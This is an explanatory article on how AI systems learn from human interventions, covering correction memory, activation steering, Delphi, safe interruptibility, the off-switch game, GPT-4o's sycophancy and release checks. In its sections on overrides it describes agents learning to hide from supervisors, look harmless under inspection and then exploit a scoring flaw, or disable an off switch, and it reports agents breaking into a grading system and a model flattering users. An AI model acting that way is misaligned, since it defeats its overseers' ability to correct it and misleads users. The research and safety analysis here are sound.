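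No single method is best for every user, so Misra and colleagues train several versions of the model and let the user's edits choose between them. For each new response, the software picks the version with the lowest

average editing so far − α × √(log *t* ÷ *n*)

where *t* is the number of the current response, *n* is how often the software has used that version, and α controls how much it experiments. Suppose α is 10 and *t* is 100. A version used 80 times with an average of 30 edits scores 27.6, and one used 20 times with an average of 32 scores 27.2. The software picks the second, because it has had less chance to prove itself. On summaries and emails with simulated users, this combination did better than methods that learned from only one kind of feedback.

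Retraining is easiest to justify for preferences that many people share. Separate weights for each user would be expensive, and Gao, Taymanov and colleagues warn that retraining can undo the safety guarantees established by testing a model before release.

### Storing corrections as instructions

Saving each correction as an instruction for later tasks takes fewer resources, but agents often ignore such instructions. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that one developer had made to coding agents over about two months, and tested whether six models would follow 29 of the developer's preferences in later tasks. The models followed 31.6% without any reminder, 42.5% when a memory program retrieved old corrections, and 55.0% with a full list of rules in the prompt. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then broke it. Compliance reached 70.1% when each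 rule stated when it applied and software checked the work against it.

Their system, TellOnce, creates such rules from conversations:

1. A language model decides whether a correction should outlast the current task. If so, it records the behaviour the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions.
2. It compares the new rule with the stored ones, and revises or replaces them if the user has changed their mind.
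3. Where possible, it writes a check, along with examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate call to a language model labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The check takes effect only if the labels agree and it gives the right result on every example.
4. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send a reply back for revision. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

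With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of responses that violated at least one preference fell from 100% to 39.2% on one set of tasks and from 56.2% to 12.6% on another, with little change in how well the agent performed the tasks. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated a preference in 68.8% of responses on the first set. Simulated users provided the corrections in these tests, and real users would be less consistent.

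In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) corrected agents working on one company, then tested them on another. Agents complied 95% of the time when they received each correction as a short command at the moment it applied, 55% when they received excerpts from the old conversations, and 10% when they had no memory. The researchers built both the system and the test, and only three of the 71 scenarios were in the category on the limits of generalisation.

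Adding a one-sentence reason to each command did not help and sometimes made compliance slightly worse, because the model might override the command after evaluating the reason. But the test only measured obedience to rules whose scope was already clear, and the reason for pushing the coffee arm helps determine the rule's scope. Software can use the reason to write the rule, then give the agent only the command.

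Other memory systems are designed to prevent hasty generalisation. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes one that does not store a correction in lasting memory if it applies only to the current task, and that attaches conditions to others. The system in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can add an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several sessions, and it gives priority to stated preferences. It cannot automatically re-add a preference that the user has rejected. Even so, some participants in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found an agent's responses less personal when the tasks covered several subjects, and found that restating a preference worked better than relying on the agent's memory.

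Users can read and edit a stored instruction, unlike a change to the weights. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved users' claims to their notes. For one agent, taking the claim back in conversation reduced later failures on related tasks from 36.3% to 33.6%, while editing the notes reduced them to 30.3%. Users therefore need access to the notes.

### Changing the computation inside the model

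Engineers can also look for the computation inside the network that produced a mistake and change it. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried this on agents that ask too many questions. They gave each agent a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items. The agent should have acted if exactly one item fitted the request and asked a question if the request was ambiguous. Four of the five small open models they studied responded to about 84% to 90% of clear requests with a needless question.

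The interventions came from a fixed rule, not from people as the title suggests. The rule had access to the correct answer, and it marked each needless question and supplied the right action. Two annotators, one of them an author, agreed closely with its labels. Interventions by people would come later and be less consistent, so the experiment shows what is possible with unusually clean labels.

The researchers recorded the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before each reply. They found the direction in those numbers that best separated cases where the model asked from cases where it acted. Shifting the activations along this direction turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Random shifts, which were milder, changed at most one case in 74. At that milder strength, the learned direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in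 four models and 75% in the fifth.

In four models, the activations showed that the network had already classified the request as clear, yet it still asked. Training these models to recognise ambiguity would therefore have targeted the wrong fault. In one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, software applied the shift only when the activations indicated both a clear request and an upcoming question. Over three runs of 200 tests, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. A prompt that told the model not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every run. However, the shift also made the model act on a few more ambiguous requests without asking.

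The researchers also tried to make the change permanent by retraining some of the weights. When they retrained only a narrow band of layers in gemma-2-2b, it applied the correction too broadly and stopped asking questions altogether, even about all 100 ambiguous requests. Retraining 18 of its 26 layers let it act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, retraining a narrow band worked, but retraining every layer removed too many useful questions. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which approach would suit a new model, and both failed. Engineers therefore have to test each retrained model on cases that resemble the corrected one but call for the opposite response.

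### Delphi and everyday moral judgement

Researchers can train a system on moral judgements they have already collected, instead of waiting for people to correct it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the best-known attempt, a model called Delphi. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Most of these judgements came from educated, white people in the United States who did paid tasks online.

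Delphi learned to take context into account. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. On judgements it had not seen in training, it agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples in their prompts, but both are now old, so we cannot tell from these scores whether Delphi would beat current models. Part of Delphi's lead may have come from learning how these annotators answered. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples.

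The 92.8% measures agreement with the annotators, not whether the judgements were right. Delphi also made mistakes that few people would. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and visitors to its website soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light in a hurry. This would be a serious fault in a system that judged driving.

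Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by applying 38 statements of human rights to each of 213 groups of people, which produced roughly 8,000 statements. Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rejection rate to 0.2%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to describe the world as it is. Delphi also judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

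In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that higher accuracy would not solve the underlying problem. Averaging a crowd's guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has one weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no answer that can be measured in this way, and the majority may be prejudiced, as with anti-Roma views in parts of Europe. Delphi's training rewards answers that match the most common judgement, although it does not literally calculate an average.

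They also object that societies improve their moral views through argument, but nobody can argue with a model's verdict or hold the model responsible for it. Saying that Delphi only describes people's opinions doesn't answer this objection, because "it's wrong" is still an instruction to the reader.

In their later paper, Jiang and colleagues do not answer each of these criticisms, but they present the judgements as those of particular participants, without endorsing them, and argue that learning from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They accept that a crowd's shared prejudices will end up in the model. As a remedy, they propose combining examples with principles so that each corrects the other, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. When they added judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong on its public website, the share of rights statements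 that the model rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a version that checks its judgements against ten moral principles.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bias, but it does not answer the objection about debate. Someone has to choose the ten principles, and a person who disagrees with a verdict still needs a way to challenge it.

### Whose values the system learns

Interventions come from an even narrower group than Delphi's annotators, because only people with access to the controls can intervene. Their reasons for intervening may have little to do with their own values. Someone who supervises delivery robots may steer them through a crowd because their employer counts deliveries. A tired operator may approve whatever ends the shift sooner. A driver may override a car to make it roll through stop signs because everyone in the neighbourhood does.

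The people the system affects often have no controls. A wheelchair user stuck behind a delivery robot cannot correct it, and the children boarding the school bus in Austin could not stop the Waymo car. A training method that treats every step without an intervention as acceptable will count their inability to intervene as approval.

Developers can handle differences between people in three main ways:

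| Approach | What happens when people disagree | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal adaptation | Each person gets their own rule | Choices that affect only that person | Ignores other people whom the choice affects |
| Pooled judgements | The most common view wins | Defaults when nobody has stated a preference | Overrules minorities and repeats shared prejudices |
| Published rules | People debate the rule openly and can challenge it | Safety, rights and other people's property | Rules conflict, leave gaps and reflect who wrote them |

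Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system adapts to each person and also pools corrections from different people. If stored rules conflict, it follows the rule of the person making the request. If that person has no rule on the matter, it follows the rule supported by the most corrections, and if there is no majority, it applies none. Counting corrections gives more weight to people who correct the system often. One person who made ten corrections would outvote four people who made two each, so counting people would be fairer.

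A system that adapts to personal preferences also has to identify whose preference matters. Suppose Ana doesn't mind drinks near computers and asks the robot arm for coffee. If the arm follows her preference, it may carry the cup over Ben's laptop, although Ben does mind. Ben's preference matters here because he would bear the damage. If ten people share the office and seven agree with Ana, pooling their views would also put Ben's laptop at risk.

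A published rule can protect Ben without anyone asking him each time. Traffic law also protects children at a school bus this way, whatever other drivers do. Lawmakers and voters can read the law and change it, which partly answers Talat and colleagues' demand for debate. But rules need interpretation. Jiang and colleagues point out that a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings.

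Most products work best when they combine all three. Published rules set the limits, a user's preferences apply within those limits to choices that affect only that user, and pooled judgements supply the defaults. If people disagree about something that affects them all and no rule covers it, the software should record each view and refer the choice to someone accountable for it. In the meantime, it should take the option that is easiest to reverse.

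### From an intervention to a rule

Before a correction affects anyone other than the person who made it, a company needs to decide what kind of lesson it contains. The errors and preferences that Guo and colleagues found in people's web browsing are a useful start, but a company also has to look for norms, which matter more where other people are affected. One procedure is:

1. Rule out an error first. If the system did what its instructions and designers intended, ask who would object to the behaviour. If only the person who intervened would, treat it as a preference. If other people would too, treat it as a possible norm.
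2. Set the scope to match: every copy of the system for an error, one person for a preference, and one community for a norm until there is evidence that it holds elsewhere.
3. Write down the rule, its conditions and exceptions, and the person's reason. If the scope is unclear, ask a question whose answer would rule out several possibilities, or apply the correction only to the current task.
4. Test the rule on cases just inside and just outside its scope.
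5. Have someone confirm any rule that will affect other people. For an error, this can be an engineer. For a norm, it should be someone accountable for the rule, after they have heard from the people it affects.
6. Keep the rule where people can read, challenge and withdraw it.

Suppose a user stops an agent from deleting a folder of old drafts and explains that the drafts belong to a colleague. The agent broke no instruction, but the colleague would object, so the correction may reflect a more general norm. A reasonable rule is to ask the owner before deleting someone else's work. This is narrower than "never delete drafts", which would stop users from clearing out their own, and broader than "never delete this folder", which would cover only this case. The company can test the rule on a shared folder, on the user's own drafts and on files whose owner has left. The rule needs an exception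 for the last case, because nobody remains to give permission. A manager can decide who is responsible for those files before the rule applies to the whole team.

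## Preventing the system from learning the wrong lesson

Training on interventions can go wrong even when every intervention was justified. A system may learn to avoid the person who steps in without correcting the fault, or it may learn to please whoever gives the feedback. Either lesson can look like progress, because people step in less often or give higher ratings.

### When stopping a robot changes its goal

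*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns 1 point, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. Nobody wanted it to stop carrying boxes, and it had done nothing wrong outside. In other settings, a robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

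Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. It should choose its actions as if nobody will ever stop it again, however often people have stopped it before, because a system that expects no interruptions has no reason to prevent them.

The first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a separate policy takes over and, for example, makes the robot stand still. The training record then contains the action "stand still", with its reward of zero, and the value the robot assigns to carrying boxes does not change.

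The method requires the button to fail at random some of the time, because if people always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn what carrying is worth. The chance that the button works rises towards 100% during training. An emergency stop that sometimes fails is unacceptable near people, so engineers would have to do this part of the training in simulation or somewhere harmless.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently

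The effect of a forced action also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the robot actually takes

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot does one job per run, and stepping outside earns nothing by itself. Once it is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. The value of going outside is then

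- 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for Q-learning
- 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45 for Sarsa.

Sorting is worth 0.6, so a robot using Q-learning goes outside, while one using Sarsa stays in. Sarsa includes the interruptions because it learns the value of what the robot actually does. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change called Safe Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

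"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a very wide class of environments. This counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, but the proofs have limited bearing on systems in use because they assume a correct reward function and describe what happens after endless exploration. The paper leaves open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. These include the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models.

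A system that ignores interruptions also cannot learn about its faults from them. RLIF does learn from them, by penalising the step before each intervention, but this gives the robot a reason to avoid supervision. Reward inference avoids this problem by penalising the behaviour itself, such as carrying coffee over a laptop, whether or not anyone is watching.

### Actions that someone overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to every case in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. The paper distinguishes two ways a system can learn to avoid overrides. The system can move into situations where overrides are less likely, for example by hiding from its supervisor. Or it can change its policy so that the policy does not trigger an override, for example by making the policy appear harmless when the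 supervisor inspects it.

In one test, a program chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task properly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned one more point in either setting. If the program chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the program to abort, and it lost 3 points.

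| Algorithm | What it learned to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Sarsa variant that ignores overrides | The same | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which search for whatever policy earns the most in total | Choose the real task, behave properly when the supervisor checks, and then exploit the flaw | 3 |

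The points leave out a 10% chance that the program landed in the setting it had not chosen. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs.

The safest outcome has the lowest score. A supervisor who keeps stopping the Q-learning program can see that the scoring has a flaw and fix it, but one who checks the last program in the table sees nothing wrong. A company that picks the training method with the highest score could therefore pick the one that produces the program best at evading its checks.

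Earlier researchers attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns from its own behaviour, as Sarsa does, or can learn about a policy it isn't following, as Q-learning does. The Sarsa variant in the table contradicts this explanation, because it uses its own policy and still ignores overrides. Langlois and Everitt show that the exact quantity an algorithm optimises determines how it responds to overrides.

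An algorithm that ignores overrides when it learns can also ignore other disruptions that it should learn to avoid. In another test, the program could earn a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to a goal, but many of its later moves then became random. The algorithms that didn't disable their off switch drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. The algorithms did not distinguish a supervisor's override from the effect of the whisky, since both replaced the chosen action with another.

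Engineers can sometimes separate human overrides from damage by choosing which action to record in the training data. For an override, they can record the action the system carried out, so that the interruption does not affect Q-learning. For damage, they can record the action the system chose, so that the system learns that its choice led to trouble. This method does not work if the override depends on the whole policy, as it did with the supervisor who ran a simulation. The tests also used tiny worlds and tables of values, so engineers would have to repeat them with any large neural network they wanted to deploy.

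### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a system's reason to resist interruption. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for conditions under which a system benefits from allowing interruption. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

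Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the person judges perfectly, they allow the good action and stop the bad one. The expected values are

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains from leaving the switch alone because it learns from the person's decision whether the action was good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the assumption behind this result, which is that the person knows the value of the action and the robot does not.

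Real people make mistakes. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

which is still better than acting or switching off. If the person is wrong half the time, the value is 3 − 4 = −1. That person's decision carries no more information than a coin toss, so the result falls halfway between always acting and always switching off. In this example, deferring beats switching off as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

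### Fallible people and overconfident robots

The obvious objection is that a robot certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is so. The table shows how the expected values change as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who is wrong 20% of the time |
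|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

At 95% confidence, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. At 100%, deferring to a perfect judge doesn't improve the expected result, and deferring to anyone who might make a mistake worsens it.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot can also be confident and wrong, in which case the calculation fails just when people most need the switch. If the robot estimates a 95% chance that its action is good when the true chance is 60%, it will act at once and lose 2 points on average, although deferring to the judge who is wrong 20% of the time would have earned 3.2.

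A 2025 paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reaches a similar result for a robot that learns people's preferences from their choices. If those people are fallible, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not. The paper warns against building such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. This is sound advice, but nobody can be sure that a system's uncertainty will be accurate in situations its designers did not anticipate.

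The judge's error rate also depends on the working conditions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If a reviewer stops only 13.6% of bad actions, as they did, and allows 97% of good ones, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20 = −1.09

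so the robot would do better to switch itself off than to ask.

Designers should not conclude that a system may disregard people it considers unreliable. In this example, a mistaken stop forgoes a gain of 10 points, while a mistaken approval loses 20. A system can therefore obey every stop from an authorised person without treating an approval as proof that an action is safe. Someone must decide who holds the switch for the toddler's car, and designers can do so before the car leaves the factory. Orseau and Armstrong likewise intend their button only for people and signals that the designers have specified.

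### Microsoft's draft code

A developer can also write rules that require its models to accept being stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect attempts to interrupt them, correct them or shut them down, and must stop working when their authorisation expires. Companies that deploy the models can adjust other behaviour but cannot switch off these requirements. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking the code.

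This avoids the weakness of the off-switch game, since the duty does not depend on how confident a model is. It is unclear whether training can make models follow it reliably. According to the same Digital Trends article, OpenAI agents recently broke into the system that was grading them, although nobody had told them to.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code. It opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one of the tests Microsoft is preparing, which checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without reversing the steps it has already completed. Reversing them, even if it seemed helpful, would be a further action that nobody had approved, and it could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The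 published examples are synthetic conversations, so they give only limited evidence of what a model would do with real files.

### Learning to please

A system that accepts every correction can still learn to please people instead of helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

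OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, which score things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and they rate answers before they know how the advice will turn out.

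OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of *w* on user ratings, the scores are

- honest: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.6 × *w*
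- flattering: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*.

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.25 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone raises it to 0.35, and the honest answer still scores higher. Both together raise it to 0.45, and training favours flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give figures for how much each change contributed, so the real mechanism may have been more complicated.

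OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also liked the model in a trial. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

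The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, which the new reward also encouraged. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the flattery. A useful check must measure something the training did not reward, such as whether an expert thinks the advice was good.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

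OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but not when they stay satisfied for years with a model that never contradicts them.

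Software agents could learn a similar lesson from approval prompts. An agent rewarded for each approval can win more approvals by choosing safer commands or by describing its commands more reassuringly. Engineers can remove much of the incentive to write reassuring descriptions by hiding them from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's automated check.

### Checks before a new version goes out

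Before releasing a new version, engineers can replay recorded situations, including some where people stepped in and others that the old version handled well, and compare the new version's choices with the ones people wanted. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool called RAMPART that turns the findings of red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, into tests that developers can repeat. Replaying encounters with stopped school buses might have caught the fault that Waymo introduced in its August 2025 update.

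Engineers can use a recording of the old robot to test the new one only as far as the first choice that differs. If the old robot turned left and the new one turns right, the recording doesn't show what would happen next, so engineers need a simulator or a supervised trial to find out.

Engineers should keep some interventions out of training so that they can test the new version on cases it has never seen. They should set aside all the data from certain operators, sites or weeks instead of picking frames at random. A three-second takeover recorded at 30 frames a second produces 90 nearly identical frames. If half of them go into training, testing on the other half measures little more than memorization.

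Suspicious feedback needs a closer look before the system trains on it. Warning signs include an operator who steps in far more often than colleagues in the same situations, a sudden burst of identical ratings, and praise for a task that failed. Limiting each person's influence also helps. If one of 20 operators supplied 400 of 1,000 corrections, using only 50 of them would cut that person's share from 40% to about 8%.

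Screening can introduce its own bias, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs from the training data is likely to do so. An unusual correction may also come from the only person who noticed a danger, or from the only wheelchair user among the testers. Engineers should therefore set such records aside for review instead of deleting them, and compare versions of the system trained with and without them.

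The two bad lessons need separate tests. Engineers can test whether a robot has learned to avoid its supervisor by offering it two equally good routes, one in the supervisor's view and one hidden, and seeing whether training has made it favour the hidden one. They can test whether a language model has learned to please users by asking it the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and checking that the answer stays the same.

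A staged release limits the harm from faults that these tests miss. Engineers give the new version to a small part of the fleet or a few users, and expand the release only if it does well. The first stage has to be long enough to reveal the faults that matter. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 trips, a stage of 5,000 trips has a 39% chance of showing it at least once, while a stage of 30,000 trips has a 95% chance. Engineers also have to measure the right things, as the GPT-4o trial showed, because a longer stage won't reveal a fault they aren't measuring.

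Engineers should keep the previous version ready so they can return to it quickly. Going back does not recover deleted files, and it may leave behind data from the faulty version. If users praised a sycophantic model for a weekend, their ratings could push the next version toward sycophancy. Engineers should therefore label each record with the version it came from, so they can find and exclude the affected ones.

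### Agreeing on changes in advance

US rules for medical devices include a formal version of these checks. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is cumbersome for software that improves through retraining. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a device together with a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. The FDA issued its guidance for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

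As the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains, a plan has three parts:

1. **A description of the changes.** Each must be specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. The plan also states whether software will make the change automatically and whether all devices will change in the same way.
2. **A protocol for making them.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and update devices, including the results it must achieve and what it will tell users.
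3. **An assessment of their impact.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and what they do together.

The current version (2025) keeps these three parts.

Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should keep test data separate from training data and generally collect the two at different sites. They should also compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a program finds 92% of tumours, and an update passes if it loses no more than one percentage point against the version before it. Five updates could each pass and still bring the rate down to 87%, which a comparison with the original would reveal. If updates had instead raised the rate to 96%, a new one that lowered it to 93% would still beat the original, and only a comparison with the latest version would show the loss.

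If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the change out. It may test again only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, because a bad change will eventually pass by luck if it is tested enough times. One with a 5% chance of passing each test has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14.

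An approved plan is legally binding, although the guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

Assessing changes together addresses one of the mistakes behind the GPT-4o update, in which each change had looked good alone. But this would not have been enough to catch the update's sycophancy, because a test plan covers only the problems people thought of when writing it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

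Such plans also work better for some lessons from interventions than for others. A robot maker could specify in advance that corrections may make an arm slower near people or keep it further from fragile objects, but may not raise its maximum force. It could not list the new rules that people will later turn out to want. Adding those rules needs a new review, just as the FDA generally requires a new application for a significant change outside the plan.

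## Measuring improvement and keeping trust justified

Checks before a release test the new version on its own. Once it is in use, the people working with it get used to it, watch it less closely or learn where it fails. To find out whether an update helped, a company has to measure both the system and the people who supervise it.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, and it doesn't always follow trust. An operator who trusts a robot may still do a job by hand because setting up the robot takes longer than it saves. Another may distrust the robot but rely on it because a heavy workload leaves no time to check. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by counting how often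 people let the system act, override it or accept a wrong answer.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting the system more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

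Trust can be right on average and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a robot arm delivers 99% of closed bottles safely but only 70% of open cups, and its operator expects 85% for both. If the arm carries equal numbers of each, the operator's overall estimate is almost right, but they will watch the bottles too closely and the cups not closely enough. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large differences in ability produce only small differences in trust. A company can test for this by asking operators to predict whether the system will succeed at each job in a sample, then comparing the predictions with the results for each type of job.

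### Why fewer interventions prove little

Suppose a warehouse robot does the same number and mix of jobs in the month before an update and the month after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, including those that operators stop in time | 100 | 80 |
| Share that operators catch | 60% | 30% |
| Interventions | 60 | 24 |
| Failures that nobody catches | 40 | 56 |

Interventions fell by 60%, but the robot failed only 20% less often. The number of failures that nobody caught rose by 40%, so the warehouse is worse off.

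The number of interventions depends on three things:

interventions = failures × catch rate + unnecessary interventions

The total doesn't show which of them changed. The catch rate may well fall after an update, because people wait longer before correcting a robot they trust. With a catch rate of 30%, the update would have had to cut failures by 43%, to about 57 (40 ÷ 0.7), just to keep uncaught failures at 40.

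The number of interventions can also rise when oversight improves. If a clearer display had helped operators catch 90% of the 80 failures, they would have intervened 72 times and missed only 8.

Waymo's statement that its cars request less remote help per mile has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how often a car needed help and didn't ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) offers somewhat better evidence. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and a successful session can still include a harmful action that nobody noticed.

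### What to measure instead

The most direct way to find missed failures is to audit a random sample of all jobs, including those where nobody stepped in. Suppose reviewers find 30 failures in the sample, and operators had caught 9 of them. That suggests operators catch 30% of failures. If they caught 24 in the whole month, there were probably about 24 ÷ 0.3 = 80 in total.

Audits take a lot of work because failures are rare. Finding 30 of the 80 would mean reviewing more than a third of the month's jobs, and the true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. Reviewers can save time by sampling more of the jobs that software rates as risky, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the total. They also need a clear definition of failure. As Gao and colleagues point out, a robot can perform every step of washing a cup without getting it clean, so someone has to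 check the result as well as the steps.

A company can measure the catch rate with less work by planting test cases, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval experiment. With 50 test cases before the update and 50 after it, a fall from 60% to 30% would be unlikely to happen by chance. But planted cases cover only the dangers somebody thought of, so the company still needs some audits to find the others.

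The severity of failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 2 of the 40 uncaught failures before the update cost 5,000 dollars each and the other 38 cost 20 dollars each, for a total of 10,760 dollars. If all 56 uncaught failures after the update cost 20 dollars each, the total is 1,120 dollars, and the update looks like a success. One month isn't enough to be sure, though, because a robot that averages two expensive failures a month will have none in about one month out of seven by chance.

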